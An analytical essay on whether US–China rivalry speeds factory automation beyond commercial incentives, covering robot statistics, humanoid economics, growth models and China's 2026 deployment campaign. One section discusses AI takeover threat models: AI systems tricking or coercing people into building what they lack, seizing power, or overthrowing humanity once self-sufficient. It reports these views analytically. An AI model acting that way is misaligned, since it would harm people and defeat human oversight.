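# Great-power rivalry and the speed of industrial automation

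## The claim, and how far factories are automated today

Physical automation is the use of machines to make, move, build and repair things in place of people. Firms have mostly automated for profit, buying a machine when it costs less than the workers it replaces or does the job better. Some writers on AI and industrial policy expect rivalry between states, above all between the United States and China, to speed up the automation of factories, logistics and weapons production beyond what commercial profit alone would bring. A further claim is that states would accept less human control over their machines to avoid falling behind.

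### The machines

Factories automate mainly with industrial robots, which are reprogrammable, move along several axes and usually take the form of an arm bolted to the floor. They weld car bodies, paint, load other machines and stack boxes. They work best when each part arrives in the same place, so a firm that buys one also pays for fixtures and feeders to position the parts, as well as safety guards and an engineer to program it.

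Mobile robots carry pallets and parts between workstations or around a warehouse. The International Federation of Robotics (IFR), the trade association behind most of the world's robot statistics, counts them separately from industrial robots, as "professional service robots", so a warehouse can automate heavily without adding to the industrial robot count. *Global Sales of Professional Service Robots Surge 24%* (LiveNews.co.nz, 2026), an IFR release, reports sales of 117,500 transport and logistics robots in 2025, up 21%.

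Humanoid robots are shaped roughly like people so that they can work in places built for people. About 7,000 full-size ones (taller than 140 cm) were sold in 2025, according to the same release. Most do specialised tasks, many need a person to steer them remotely, and the IFR sees no strong business case for them in industry yet. Timothy B. Lee, a journalist who covers robotics, gave a reason in *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, a debate with Ajeya Cotra of the AI evaluation group METR. For most tasks, he said, a simpler robot that costs less and lasts longer can do 90% of the work, and a person can set the box of parts next to it. Cotra thinks humanoids are limited more by their software than by their bodies. If so, machines much like those now on sale could become useful once the software improves enough.

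Automated lines join arms, conveyors, machine tools and inspection cameras under one control system, so that a part goes from raw material to finished product with little human handling. Even in nearly full automation, as Cotra describes it, somebody still picks things up and puts them down. Robot counts understate this kind of automation, because a bottling plant or a chemical works can run with a handful of staff and hardly any robots, but they are still the best figures for comparing countries.

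### Installations and density

Factories worldwide had 5 million industrial robots in use (the operational stock) in 2025, more than double the number seven years earlier, according to IFR's *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally* (2026). The IFR also counts new installations each year and calculates robot density, the number of robots in use per 10,000 manufacturing employees. The table gives the latest figures for both, all from the IFR's *World Robotics 2026*, which covers 2025. The densities are as reported in Evertiq's *Bara fyra länder har mer robotiserad industri än Sverige* (2026), a Swedish trade-press article on the IFR's November release.

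| | Robots installed in 2025 | Change on 2024 | Robots per 10,000 manufacturing employees |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | 354,000 | +20% | 193 |
| United States | 38,500 | +12% | 323 |
| Japan | 36,200 | −19% | 452 |
| South Korea | 30,000 | −1% | 1,066 |
| Germany | under 25,000 | −8% | 469 |
| World | 603,000 | +11% | 152 |

China installed 59% of the world's new robots, about nine times as many as the United States. But it ranks 19th in robot density, the number of robots per manufacturing worker, while the United States ranks 8th. China's manufacturing workforce is so large that even 354,000 new robots a year amount to few per worker. It is catching up fast, with density up 147% since 2020, compared with about 24% for North America.

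Older figures that put China ahead of the United States on robot density were wrong. IFR's *Global Robot Density in Factories Doubled in Seven Years* (2024) ranked China third in the world, with 470 robots per 10,000 employees against 295 for the United States. In *China's Robot Density is Overstated*, ameliakmichael worked backwards from that figure. China had about 1.76 million robots in 2023, so a density of 470 implied only 37 million manufacturing workers. That nearly matches a line in the Chinese statistical yearbook for "urban non-private units", a category left over from the command economy that omits private firms. China's 2023 census found 105 million manufacturing employees at employers of all kinds, plus 18 million self-employed. Dividing by 105 million gives a density of 167.

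In its next edition, the IFR switched to updated Chinese labor data and published a figure of 166 robots per 10,000 workers in China for 2024. With a stock of about 2 million robots, that implies some 120 million workers, so the federation now seems to count the self-employed too. The change makes comparisons across editions unreliable. The IFR's world average fell from 162 for 2023 to 132 for 2024, almost certainly because of the added Chinese workers rather than a drop in the number of robots.

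The countries are even closer when compared by new robots per worker. By a rough calculation, China bought between 29 and 34 robots for every 10,000 manufacturing workers in 2025, depending on whether the self-employed are counted. The United States, with about 12.9 million such workers, bought 30, and Japan, with about 10.5 million, bought 34. The workforce figures are a year or two older than the robot figures. A larger share of China's purchases probably adds to its fleet, since Japan and the United States have older machines to replace.

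National averages also don't show how few firms own robots. *I Haven't Worked in Industry, But I'm Right About America's Robot Problem* (2025), from the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank, cites survey figures in which only 8.3% of American manufacturers had adopted robots. Another 14% thought robots applicable to their business but did not use them, and 55% thought them not applicable. The foundation wrote the piece to argue for more government support and is plainly frustrated with these firms. The 55% may be slow to adopt useful technology, or they may have judged correctly that robots would not be worth the cost.

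### What the claim compares

The claim concerns additional automation, meaning the difference between the automation that happens when states compete and the automation that profit-seeking firms would have carried out anyway. If a government pays part of the price of a robot that a carmaker was going to buy regardless, the robot fleet grows, but the subsidy has added no automation. A large or fast-growing fleet is therefore little evidence for the claim by itself. State action is also not the same as rivalry, since a government may subsidize robots because its population is ageing or because it wants growth.

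Estimating the gap requires a guess at what firms would have done on their own. ITIF's *Chinese Manufacturers Use 12 Times More Robots Than U.S. Manufacturers* (2023) based its guess on wages, because a robot pays for itself sooner where labor is expensive. In 2021, China had 8 times as many robots as its wages predicted, while the United States had 70% of its predicted number. ITIF attributed China's lead to government policy rather than market forces.

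Its calculation used a Chinese density of 322, from before the correction. If that figure was too high by the same factor of nearly three, the eightfold excess shrinks to roughly threefold. China would then be close to Taiwan (3.2 times the expected number) and Singapore (2.8), and below South Korea (4.8). Policy may explain part of the remaining excess, but the method attributes to policy everything that wages fail to predict, including the effects of worker shortages and a country's mix of industries. The mix matters because carmakers and electronics firms buy many robots wherever they are.

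The IFR's president, Jane Heffner, attributes China's success in robotics to a national strategy begun ten years ago, according to Xinhua's *China remains world's largest industrial robot market* (2026), but the federation also expects ageing and labor shortages to keep driving demand. The federation represents robot makers, and Heffner is also an executive at a robot maker's parent group, as Popa (2026) points out in *China installs 59% of new factory robots as EU installations fall 11%*. Her attribution could still be right, but it is an opinion, not a measurement. Stanford's SCCEI, in *Rise of the Robots in China*, summarizes academic work that attributes the growth of automation there to scarce workers, higher pay and a wish to stop stages of industrial production from moving abroad. Popa's breakdown by industry also suggests commercial motives. Chinese food and drink firms installed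 86% more robots in 2024 and then 37% fewer in 2025, a swing typical of business investment.

Rivalry could also change where robots are installed without much changing their total number. The IFR expects trade and industrial policy to move some factories into high-wage countries, raising demand for automation there. It thinks this may shift the regional pattern while the long-term growth trend continues.

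Other versions of the claim look further ahead. In *The Industrial Explosion*, Davidson and Hadshar (2025) imagine AI good enough to run robot factories that build more robot factories. They expect rival states to compete for the military technology this would make possible, and they think a fast enough process could give the leading country a decisive economic and military advantage. In that scenario, commercial automation would already be moving quickly, so rivalry would have to speed it up further for the claim to hold.

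### Five premises

The argument that great-power rivalry speeds up automation and weakens human control has five premises, and a reader can accept some and reject others.

1. *Rivalry makes industrial capacity worth more to a state than to its buyers.* A shell factory that stands half idle in peacetime is a bad investment for its owner and may be a good one for a defense ministry. The extra worth is its security value: what additional output or capacity is worth to a state because of its rivals, beyond what customers would pay. Much of it lies in surge capacity, the ability to raise output quickly in a crisis.

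2. *States act on this at a scale that changes what firms install.* Governments announce a great deal. With factories worldwide installing some 600,000 robots a year, a program that pays for a few thousand would barely register, and neither would a large one that mostly pays for machines already on order.

3. *The push yields working machines that spread.* A government in a hurry can also get more output by hiring, by adding shifts or by simplifying the product, and none of these is automation. Subsidies can buy machines that stand unused, or that exist only on paper. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation itself concedes that some Chinese firms may have faked installations to collect the money, though it doubts that most did.

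4. *Legal and labor limits give way.* Safety standards, permits, union contracts and a shortage of technicians all slow the installation of machines that firms or governments have already decided to buy. If these hold firm, extra money mostly lengthens the queue.

5. *States accept less human control to keep up.* Human control here means a person's real ability to understand, direct and stop what a system does. It differs from human labor, and the two can come apart in either direction. A factory without a single worker on the floor may have engineers who can halt any machine in it. In the early stage that Davidson and Hadshar describe, factories are full of people, but AI systems monitor them through cameras and microphones and tell them what to do.

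The claim about speed could be true even if the claim about control is false, since a state might pay for far more machinery and keep its officials and engineers firmly in charge of it. The reverse is also possible, since a military could hand decisions to software in a few weapons plants while the wider economy automated no faster than it would have in peace.

### Why AI's need for human workers matters

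People who study the risk of AI escaping human control care about factory robots because AI still depends on human labor. Workers build and repair the power stations, chip plants and data centers that AI runs on, and mine the materials for them. This dependence would end with AI self-sufficiency, which Ajeya Cotra described in a January 2026 essay as the point at which AI systems and their machines could go on making more copies of themselves indefinitely even if every human suddenly died. AI systems that killed everyone before reaching that point would eventually stop running too. Cotra does not think the dependence guarantees safety, since AI systems might trick or coerce people into building what they lacked, or take power while still relying on human labor. But while the dependence lasts, it gives any such system a reason to keep people alive, and it gives people time. Davidson and Hadshar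 conclude that, other things equal, faster growth in robot production means AI could overthrow humanity sooner.

How long AI depends on human workers will be decided by what people choose to build as well as by what AI can do. If humans go on maintaining power plants themselves, even a very capable AI may struggle to do without them. Cotra expects firms to automate such work within a couple of years of the technology being ready, and thinks self-sufficient AI is more likely than not within ten years. Lee gives it less than a 10% chance within twenty years, with a median of fifty, because robots break down, many jobs are scattered across mines and crawl spaces, and much of what chip workers know isn't in any textbook. If Cotra is right about the profit motive, firms will automate AI's supply chain about as fast as the technology allows, and governments could do little to speed it up. If Lee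 is right, many tasks will stay with people because replacing them is unprofitable, and a state willing to install machines at a loss could end the dependence sooner. Subsidies would help less with Lee's other objection, that nobody yet knows how to make robot hands and motors as durable as a human body.

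## Why a state might automate past the point of profit

### What a robot is worth to a firm

A firm buys a robot if the wages it saves will cover the price soon enough. Firms usually want their money back within a few years, because the robot may break, demand may fall, or a better model may come out.

Humanoid robots in China are mostly unprofitable for their buyers. *Embodied AI*, a 2026 report from MERICS, a Berlin think tank that studies China, includes a calculation by the brokerage Guotai Securities. Guotai assumes labor costs of 80,000 yuan a year (about $11,000) and a buyer who wants to recover the purchase price in two years. A humanoid that replaces one worker is worth 160,000 yuan to that buyer. Chinese humanoids cost 300,000 to 500,000 yuan on average, so the buyer would lose 140,000 to 340,000 yuan on each. On 10,000 robots, a number that appears in Chinese targets, the loss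 would be 1.4 to 3.4 billion yuan.

Guotai assumes that a robot works as well as a person. The founder of UBTech, a leading Chinese humanoid maker, says that humanoids in Chinese factories are only half as efficient as people, which would halve what a firm should pay for one. But a robot can also work through the night. The table shows how much each assumption matters.

| | Worth to the firm over two years | Loss per robot | Loss on 10,000 robots |
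|---|---|---|---|
| As productive as a person, one shift | 160,000 yuan | 140,000–340,000 yuan | 1.4–3.4 billion yuan |
| Half as productive, one shift | 80,000 yuan | 220,000–420,000 yuan | 2.2–4.2 billion yuan |
| Half as productive, three shifts | 240,000 yuan | 60,000–260,000 yuan | 0.6–2.6 billion yuan |

The last row includes no time for charging or repairs, and none of the rows includes the cost of electricity, maintenance or the engineers who set the robot up. Prices are falling, though, because Chinese makers are in a price war. The cheapest well-known model, Unitree's G1, sells for under 100,000 yuan, but it is only the size of a child.

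Writers who expect much more capable AI use the same rule and get payback times of weeks or months. In *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, Binder (2026) imagines a $30,000 robot that works around the clock in place of a person paid $30 an hour. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, means AI that can do the work people do at a competitive cost.) The robot saves about $263,000 a year in wages, more than twenty times as much as Guotai's, and pays for itself in six weeks. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) estimates six months for a $100,000 robot. Both calculations assume a robot that can do whatever a human worker can.

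If robots become that good, firms will buy all they can get without subsidies. Subsidies can increase adoption most while a robot still costs more than it saves, as most humanoids do now.

### What a rival adds

A state may value the robot for reasons the firm ignores. One is security value, which exists only because the state has rivals. For the state, the purchase makes sense if the wages saved plus the security value cover the price. In Guotai's example, the security value has to be at least 140,000 yuan per robot. Since no customer pays for security value, the state has to subsidize the purchase, order the firm to buy the robot, or buy the goods the robot makes.

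Humanoids' current output can't be worth that much. Ten thousand of them, each half as productive as a person and working a single shift, do the work of 5,000 people in a country with more than 100 million manufacturing workers. The security value would have to come from what early purchases make possible, such as cheaper robots later, domestic suppliers, and factories that could switch to making weapons. Davidson and Hadshar collect evidence on how fast costs fall with experience in related industries and guess that the cost of robots will halve after the number of robots doubles one to five times. A 300,000-yuan humanoid needs a price cut of a little under half to pass Guotai's test. That could take anywhere from about 2 to about 23 times as many robots as exist now.

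But cheaper robots would also be useful to a country with no rivals. A government willing to wait four years instead of two to recover its money would value Guotai's robot at 320,000 yuan, enough to buy the cheaper humanoids, even if it gave no weight to national security. An unprofitable purchase by a state is therefore weak evidence of rivalry.

Rivalry matters most when a state cares about relative gains (how much it gains compared with its rival) as well as absolute gains (how much more it has than before). *The AI Industrial Explosion, Part 1*, the first of the longer papers behind Binder's essay, gives an example of two fully automated countries of equal size. Each could grow at a continuous rate of 0.8 a year by reinvesting everything it made. One does so, while the other reinvests half and consumes the rest.

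After two years, the country that reinvests everything produces about five times as much as at the start, and the other a little over twice as much. The second country's people have consumed half of its output along the way, but it has gone from being its rival's equal to having less than half its rival's production. If factories can make missiles as easily as houses, its government may wish it had reinvested more. If both countries reinvest everything, they stay equal but both populations go without, even though each government is acting sensibly given what it fears from the other.

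Rivalry could also sustain demand after consumers have all they want. In the discussion under Binder's paper, a reader asked who would buy a car every other day in an economy that doubled every month. Another reader answered that whoever controlled the AI could have arms races, and that arms races have no limit on cost.

### How fast an automated economy could grow

The argument that automation has a very large security value depends on compounding growth. Today, a country that builds many extra factories soon runs out of workers to staff them. Americans therefore consume about four-fifths of what they produce, and most of the rest replaces worn-out equipment. If machines could do all the work, a country could build machines to staff its new factories and use each year's output to produce more the next year.

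Binder estimates the speed from input-output tables, which record what each industry buys from every other. The economist Wassily Leontief developed them in the 1930s and used them in 1945 to project how much steel the United States would need in 1950. His projection was within a couple of percentage points. Military planners then used the method to study how quickly industry could remobilize for a war with the Soviet Union. Binder uses the American tables for 2017, which cover about 400 industries, along with data on the machines and buildings each industry holds.

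Let *x* be the list of every industry's yearly output. In an economy that reinvests everything and grows evenly at rate *g*, output has exactly three uses:

*x* = *Ax* + *Dx* + *gBx*

*Ax* is the materials and parts that production uses up, *Dx* is the replacement of worn-out capital, and *Bx* is the stock of machines and buildings that the industries need. *gBx* is therefore what it takes to expand that stock at rate *g*. The mathematician John von Neumann showed how to find the fastest growth rate such an economy can sustain. To account for replacing human workers, Binder adds the cost of robots and computer chips to each industry's needs.

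With allowances for construction delays and costlier mining, the growth rate is 0.59 a year if factories run at emergency rates, so output doubles in about 14 months. If factories never stop, it doubles in nine months. If robots and chips were ten times as expensive and factories kept today's hours, doubling would take just over two years. It would also take closer to two years than one in an economy that gave up fossil fuels. Binder works out the delays industry by industry in *The AI Industrial Explosion, Part 3*, but this makes little difference. He argues that if people still had to do one task in twenty, production could grow twentyfold before it needed more workers, because people whose tasks were automated could move to the remaining ones.

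Binder calls this conservative because he assumes no new technology beyond the automation itself. But that automation is an enormous exception, since his robots can do every job in mining, construction and manufacturing, and Lee's doubts about the durability of robot hands and motors apply to all of them. Binder partly concedes this, saying that economists who predict slow growth are implicitly predicting that full automation won't happen, and that they may be right. The tables give a maximum growth rate for a fully automated economy, but they don't estimate the likelihood that anyone will build one.

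Davidson and Hadshar reach a similar figure for how quickly robots could double in number once AI can control them well. American manufacturing added about $2.6 trillion of value in 2022 using $5.4 trillion of physical capital, so they estimate that at that rate it would take about two years to produce as much capital as it uses. They expect better management by AI to cut this to a year or less.

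The other method uses the payback calculation again. A $100,000 humanoid doing $240,000 of work a year pays for itself in five months. The real doubling time would be longer, because at that speed firms would have to build new factories in weeks and could no longer spread the cost of each one over ten years. Allowing for this and for cheaper AI labor brings the estimate back to about a year.

Davidson and Hadshar call their work a rough research note, and one passage in their appendix gives "a few years" instead. Their agreement with Binder is also less reassuring because they credit him and a colleague with suggesting their first method, and he thanks Davidson for comments on his papers.

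### What a two-year lead would buy

If output doubles every year, a country two years ahead of its rival produces four times as much. Binder uses this example to show the military stakes, since an automated economy could make shells and drones without defense workers and would need ever fewer soldiers to use them. But the ratio holds only once both countries are growing at top speed, which he expects to take years.

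An economy built around shops, offices and houses has too few machine tools and too little steel to expand many times over right away. Binder thinks that factories would, if anything, hire more people at first, and that goods would become more expensive as investors bid for machinery. Electricity generation would double in about four years and again in another two. At that pace, a country that started two years before its rival would have only twice the rival's electricity six years after starting, and the fourfold lead would come later.

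Binder's model also gives an idea of how much rivalry could speed up the transition. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* notes that outside capital would flood into robots that paid for themselves so quickly, so the transition would begin without any state's help. But a frightened government could hold down consumption and push more output into investment. In *The AI Industrial Explosion, Part 2*, Binder says that a military buildup or geopolitical race would have this effect. In his model, with factories running at emergency rates and a half-year construction delay, energy output doubles in 5.3 years if the country reinvests 30% of its output, and in 4.1 years if it reinvests 70%. Reinvesting more than 70% doesn't help, because machinery makers can't expand any faster.

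So rivalry might bring the first doubling forward by a bit over a year. The effect grows with time. The country reinvesting 70% quadruples its energy output in six years, while the one reinvesting 30% takes eight and a half. A government that cared only about absolute gains might not mind the wait, but one watching a rival probably would.

### Whether states would pay for the lead

Nuclear weapons are the obvious reason to doubt that a production lead is worth so much. A country whose warheads would survive an attack can destroy the attacker's cities, however many tanks the attacker has built. The Soviet economy was probably never much more than half the size of the American one, yet the Soviet Union deterred the United States for decades.

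Carl Shulman, an independent researcher who has thought about AI-driven growth for about twenty years, thinks nuclear deterrence could fail. In a 2024 interview with 80,000 Hours, *Carl Shulman on the economy and national security after AGI*, he describes a leading country with thousands of interceptors for each enemy missile and swarms of tiny drones that find and sabotage enemy warheads on the ground. He thinks a country one or two years behind might be unable to resist. He says fear of being helpless would probably drive each bloc more than the desire to dominate.

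Shulman's scenario needs much faster growth than Binder's. Binder estimates that a one-year lead is worth a factor of two, while Shulman expects doubling times of months and at one point imagines twelve doublings in a year, which would multiply the leader's robot fleet by 4,096. Forethought's *When will AI transform the physical world?*, a podcast with Davidson and the philosopher Will MacAskill, suggests that even having twice a rival's GDP could amount to 30 years of technological advantage, enough for military dominance. The Soviet case makes it hard to be confident of this, because a country that sees its deterrent slipping can build more warheads, hide them better, or threaten to use them early.

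Even with deterrence, states can fight wars without using nuclear weapons, and in those wars the side with more shells and drones has an advantage. A production lead would therefore still be worth something, though less than Binder's ratio suggests.

The gains are also distant. Binder says nobody knows whether AGI will arrive in 2030 or 2050, and elected governments face voters every few years. This hardly matters for a small program. The largest loss in Guotai's example, 3.4 billion yuan, is under half a billion dollars, and a large state might pay that for a slim chance of a big advantage. A million robots at the same prices would lose 140 to 340 billion yuan, and a government would need to be much more confident of the advantage to accept that loss. Shulman points out that the United States and China already subsidize chip factories at home, and that Washington restricts exports of AI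 chips, although AI had not yet changed the military balance when he spoke. These policies are some evidence that states act on expected gains. But chips are useful now, so the policies don't show how much a government would pay for an advantage decades away.

Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, doubts that being first matters as much as people assume. In *National security and economic competitiveness implications of AI*, Ding (2023) told a US Senate committee that a country's long-run growth depends heavily on diffusion, the spread of a technology through the whole economy. One of his historical examples is Britain's industrial revolution. He told ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology, that Britain outpaced France and the Netherlands more through the slow spread of iron machinery into many industries than through the famous cotton boom.

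Ding thought China was weak at diffusion. He split the indicators in a global innovation index into two groups, one for producing new technology and one for spreading it. China's average rank for producing technology was 13.8, close to the United States' 11.9, but its average rank for spreading it was 47.2, compared with 26.9 for the United States. He also listed industrial robots among the technologies that Chinese firms had been slow to adopt. That claim is now partly out of date, since MERICS reports that Chinese factories installed more robots over five years than the rest of the world combined. On the IFR's corrected figures, though, China still has fewer robots per manufacturing worker than the United States.

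If Ding is right, a state worried about its rival should spend less on being first with humanoids and more on getting ordinary robots into the many factories that have none. Rivalry would still drive this automation, but it would need technicians and advisers to small firms as much as purchase subsidies. Ding limits his argument to economic growth and acknowledges that leading in innovation may matter more for military power.

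Binder answers that diffusion would only delay an industrial explosion, and that a few years' delay is small compared with the uncertainty about when AGI will arrive. That may be a fair reply about whether the explosion happens, but it is a poor one about who wins, because a few years is longer than the two-year lead that he says would give a country four times the production. A country that got AGI second but put it into factories faster could overtake the leader.

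There may also be less of a race than American politicians suppose. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI governance at Cambridge, has argued that the race is partly rhetoric. In *Competing AI strategies for the US and China*, Chan (2026) told a US House committee that Chinese policymakers are not aiming for AGI and want AI as a general-purpose technology for the economy. *The Need for Consumer-Focused Domestic AI Diffusion* (Culbreth, 2026) quotes Chan's remark that China "is running a different kind of race". MERICS is less sure, and lists AGI as a possible aim of China's work on robots, alongside growth and military power.

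Chan's account weakens the idea of a sprint to AGI more than it weakens the case for automating factories, which is much of what a diffusion strategy involves. But it makes rivalry a less likely motive for automating them, because a government that installs robots to raise growth is pursuing absolute gains and would probably install many of them even without a rival.

Rhetoric can still increase spending, because a government that wrongly believes it is in a race will buy robots as readily as one that is right. Its rival may then see the robots and start racing in earnest. Shulman thinks the great powers could agree to slow down if they foresaw the danger early enough, since each would lose from a runaway AI or another bloc's dominance. But he notes that this would be harder than restricting nuclear power, which any country could do alone without becoming militarily helpless. Binder is more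 pessimistic. He argues that even if the United States and China both held back, they would have to stop every other country from building the robots, and he expects that at least one would refuse.

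## How China's government puts robots to work

China's government is trying to get humanoid robots into factories, warehouses and hospitals before most of them pay for themselves. It treats them as the leading example of embodied AI, meaning AI that perceives and acts through a physical machine. Beijing rarely buys the robots itself. It uses plans, funds, subsidies, training centers and standards to make them cheaper or better, and since June 2026 it has also told provinces and state-owned firms to find uses for them.

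### From a plan to a factory floor

China's 15th Five-Year Plan sets the country's priorities from 2026 to 2030. In DigiChina's *Technology in China's 15th Five-Year Plan* (2026), Paul Triolo of the Asia Society points out that the plan ranks embodied AI alongside quantum technology and nuclear fusion. It also promises large demonstration programs and ways for the state to share investors' risk. To put the plan into effect, officials must bring thousands of sector and regional plans into line with it, according to IFR's *China Makes AI-powered Robots Core of National Strategy* (2026).

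A national program may reach factories only as advice. "Robot+", which promotes robots across many industries, runs partly through city plans. In Chongqing, the economic commission asked for examples of good uses, picked some, and circulated them in April 2026 in its *Notice on Promoting Chongqing's 2026 "Robot+" Applications*. Factory managers can learn from the list what has worked nearby, but they don't have to act on it.

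According to MERICS, "Robot+" and a newer roadmap, "AI + Manufacturing", aim to build pilot lines for humanoids and to double the robot density of Chinese manufacturing by 2030. Doubling the 2025 density would mean about 390 robots per 10,000 workers, more than the United States has now. But density more than doubled in the previous five years, so China could hit the target without speeding up. The broader "AI Plus" plan sets targets of 70% penetration for AI devices and applications by 2027 and 90% by 2030. Rebecca Arcesati (2026), in *China's next five-year bet on AI*, treats such numbers as signals to officials and firms about where Beijing wants them to put their effort.

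China's government supports robot makers through investment funds. A national venture capital fund and three regional ones will put 1 trillion yuan into robotics and other young industries over 20 years. Robot makers whose investors are willing to wait for returns can sell below cost for longer, so factories pay less for robots.

Subsidies come mostly from cities and districts. Under *Policies to Promote Innovation in the Embodied AI Industry* (2026), Minhang, a district of Shanghai, refunds up to 30% of what a firm spends developing robot parts, with a limit of 30 million yuan (just over $4 million), and up to 30% of its computing costs. The district also supports firms that buy new embodied AI products if the seller is an unrelated company and the buyer adapts the product and puts it to use. Those conditions make it harder to collect money for a sham sale.

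MERICS found that some local governments discount humanoids directly. A 30% discount probably wouldn't be enough on its own to make one worth buying, because the buyer of a 300,000-yuan humanoid would still pay 210,000 yuan for a machine that Guotai Securities values at 160,000.

China's training centers address a shortage of data on physical tasks. Language models learned from text on the internet, but nobody has systematically collected records of hands gripping bottles or sliding trays into microwaves. At the centers, people in motion-capture suits fold laundry while sensors record their movements, and robots repeat the same tasks for hours. China had opened more than 70 of these centers by the end of June 2026 and had over 40 more planned or under construction, according to Xinhua's *China rolls out AI "classrooms" to fuel humanoid robot boom* (2026). The founder of a Hangzhou robot firm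 told Xinhua that the training data for a single application could previously cost a company tens of millions of yuan. Some centers also introduce robot makers to potential customers, including manufacturers, hospitals and energy companies.

Standards should make robot data easier to share, since MERICS blames the difficulty on a lack of them. A standard for the quality of training data, drafted by more than 40 organizations, was due to take effect on 1 November 2026. The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) has also set up a committee on humanoid standards. Standards matter to factories mainly because they let buyers compare robots and judge which are safe to put next to people.

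### The campaign of June 2026

These tools all leave the decision to factories, and few want to be the first to buy. Trivium China's *Beijing turns SOEs into humanoid robot test beds* (2026) calls this a chicken-and-egg problem, because humanoids need experience in real workplaces to become good enough for anyone to want them.

In June 2026 MIIT and SASAC, the commission that supervises the central government's companies, issued a joint order, the *Notice on the 2026 Campaign for Real-World Training of Humanoid Robots and Embodied AI*. It went to the central state firms and to ten provincial governments: Beijing, Tianjin, Shanghai, Jiangsu, Zhejiang, Shandong, Hubei, Hunan, Guangdong and Sichuan. Each province had to pick at least 20 workplaces, and each participating state firm at least ten. Provinces had to cover at least two of three fields: industry, services and "special" work such as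 emergency rescue.

The *Work Plan Form for Real-World Training of Humanoid Robots and Embodied AI*, which the provinces and firms had to fill in, includes a sample entry showing the kind of job the agencies had in mind. At the end of a battery production line, workers plug in and unplug test connectors that carry several hundred volts, and risk burns from an electric arc. The plant makes many models in small batches, so ordinary automation is difficult. A humanoid would have to recognize the connectors at least 98% of the time, position them to within half a millimeter, finish each operation within 15 seconds and succeed at least 99% of the time.

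Once a province or firm has chosen a workplace, the campaign proceeds in stages:

1. The factory, a robot maker, software and parts suppliers and research institutes form a consortium. They agree on goals, on who owns the resulting technology and on how to share the gains.
2. The factory opens its workstation, changing it as little as possible. The robot trains on the real job, and the consortium collects data and refines the software.
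3. The factory or an outside body tests the success rate, efficiency, safety and cost of the robot and writes a report.
4. If the robot passes, the province or state firm pushes it into similar workplaces. The official slogan is "validate one, deploy a batch, drive a wider field".

Factories can also lease robots or pay according to results, which moves some of the risk from the buyer to the maker. The agencies told provinces to allow for upgrades and keep the option to withdraw in fields where the technology is changing fast, so they evidently expect some of these robots to be obsolete soon.

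MIIT and SASAC committed no money of their own in the notice. They asked provinces and state firms to pay through special funds and awards, and promised favorable treatment in later policies and projects to those that did well. Arcesati points out that many local governments are short of cash. Some will therefore be tempted to meet the quota as cheaply as possible.

The best-known target, in the Chinese text, is for more than 100 high-value applications that help create the *capacity* to deploy robots on a scale of ten thousand. Caixin's *China Targets 10,000 Humanoid Robots in Commercial Use by End-2026* (2026) and many other reports instead describe 10,000 humanoids at work by the end of the year. An official could claim success under the Chinese wording with far fewer than 10,000 robots in use. Robot dogs and humanoids on wheels also count, and the form records the number of robots each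 workplace plans to deploy. The one safeguard against padding is that near-identical workplaces count as one.

Wei Wei, MIIT's head of science and technology, told a press conference that by 19 October robots were working or on trial in more than 300 priority settings, including warehouses, restaurants, shops and homes (*China expects humanoid robot production to exceed 100,000 units this year*, 2026). If ten provinces supplied 20 workplaces each, state firms may have supplied the other 100 or so, which is the combined minimum quota for ten firms. SASAC supervises roughly a hundred firms, so most of them may have had little involvement.

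Wei did not say how many robots were in those settings. The sample entry on the form plans for ten, and at that rate 300 workplaces would have 3,000. Reaching 10,000 would take an average of 33 per workplace. Even 10,000 would equal less than 3% of the industrial robots that Chinese factories installed in 2025. Provinces and firms had until 30 November to file their final reports, and the October figures are the latest official ones.

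### What the humanoids do, and who buys them

China's output of humanoid robots has grown very quickly, though estimates differ. For 2025, MERICS counts 12,800 made in China, about 90% of the world total, and Xinhua counts 14,400 shipped, about 80%. Economic Information Daily's *Two Agencies Launch Real-World Training Campaign* (2026) puts shipments at about 17,000. The IFR's worldwide count of about 7,000 covers only full-size robots, so many of the Chinese machines must be small.

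Beijing Municipal Government's *2026 World Robot Conference Concludes* (2026) cites an industry report that China shipped more than 40,000 humanoids in the first half of 2026, 97% of the global total. Wei also said that China had produced more than 40,000 by the end of June, which could mean either output in the first half of the year or all the humanoids made so far. If it is the total so far, growth has been much slower than the headline figure suggests. MIIT expects output to pass 100,000 in 2026.

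Much of this output isn't used on production lines. MERICS lists training centers and research labs among the main users of the 2025 robots, along with logistics and manufacturing. Some of the demand is circular, because the state helps fund centers that need robots to teach robots. Other robots are made for consumers. Zhang (2026), in *PrimeBOT's 10,000th personal robot rolls off production line*, reports that PrimeBOT finished its 10,000th "personal robot" in November, two weeks after its 5,000th. It is aimed at homes, shops and schools. Shipments also aren't always sales, because a program launched at the August robot conference will offer free trials of robots in 1,000 settings a year.

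In factories, most humanoids still do one simple job at one site. MERICS describes them carrying loads, sorting materials and checking quality. UBTech's founder put their efficiency at half a person's, but some recent reports put it well above that. At a tablet factory in Nanchang, eight robots from the maker AgiBot run the full quality inspection alongside human workers. According to *China's embodied intelligence is moving from stage to factory floor* (Chi, 2026), an article in the state-run *Global Times*, project managers put the robots at 80 to 90% of human efficiency and say they have logged more than 3,000 continuous hours. AgiBot planned to have 100 robots of this model deployed by the third quarter of 2026. Its competitor Galbot says it has placed more than a thousand robots in factories belonging to companies such as Bosch, Toyota and SAIC.

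If the Nanchang figures hold up, a humanoid working three shifts at 80 to 90% of a worker's efficiency would save 384,000 to 432,000 yuan in wages over Guotai's two years, before electricity and repairs. That is more than the cheaper humanoids cost, so firms could start buying them for profit. The campaign would then have brought forward, perhaps by a few years, purchases that firms were going to make anyway. But inspecting tablets is a narrow task in a tidy building, and the figures come from people with an interest in the project.

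Elsewhere the robots are much less capable. At the 2026 World Humanoid Robot Games, a robot in a mock restaurant failed to pick up a sausage that was thinner than usual. Wang Xingxing, the founder of Unitree, thinks the turning point will come when a robot can do about 80% of tasks in 80% of unfamiliar places on a simple instruction. He thinks that is two to three years away if all goes well. A robot school in Hangzhou trained its first class of 30 robots for more than two months, and four of them were then put to work, according to Guangming Online's *Out of the robot classroom* (2026). One inspects a Nestlé workshop in Tianjin. The other three work as a museum guide, a tour guide at the school and a pianist in South Korea.

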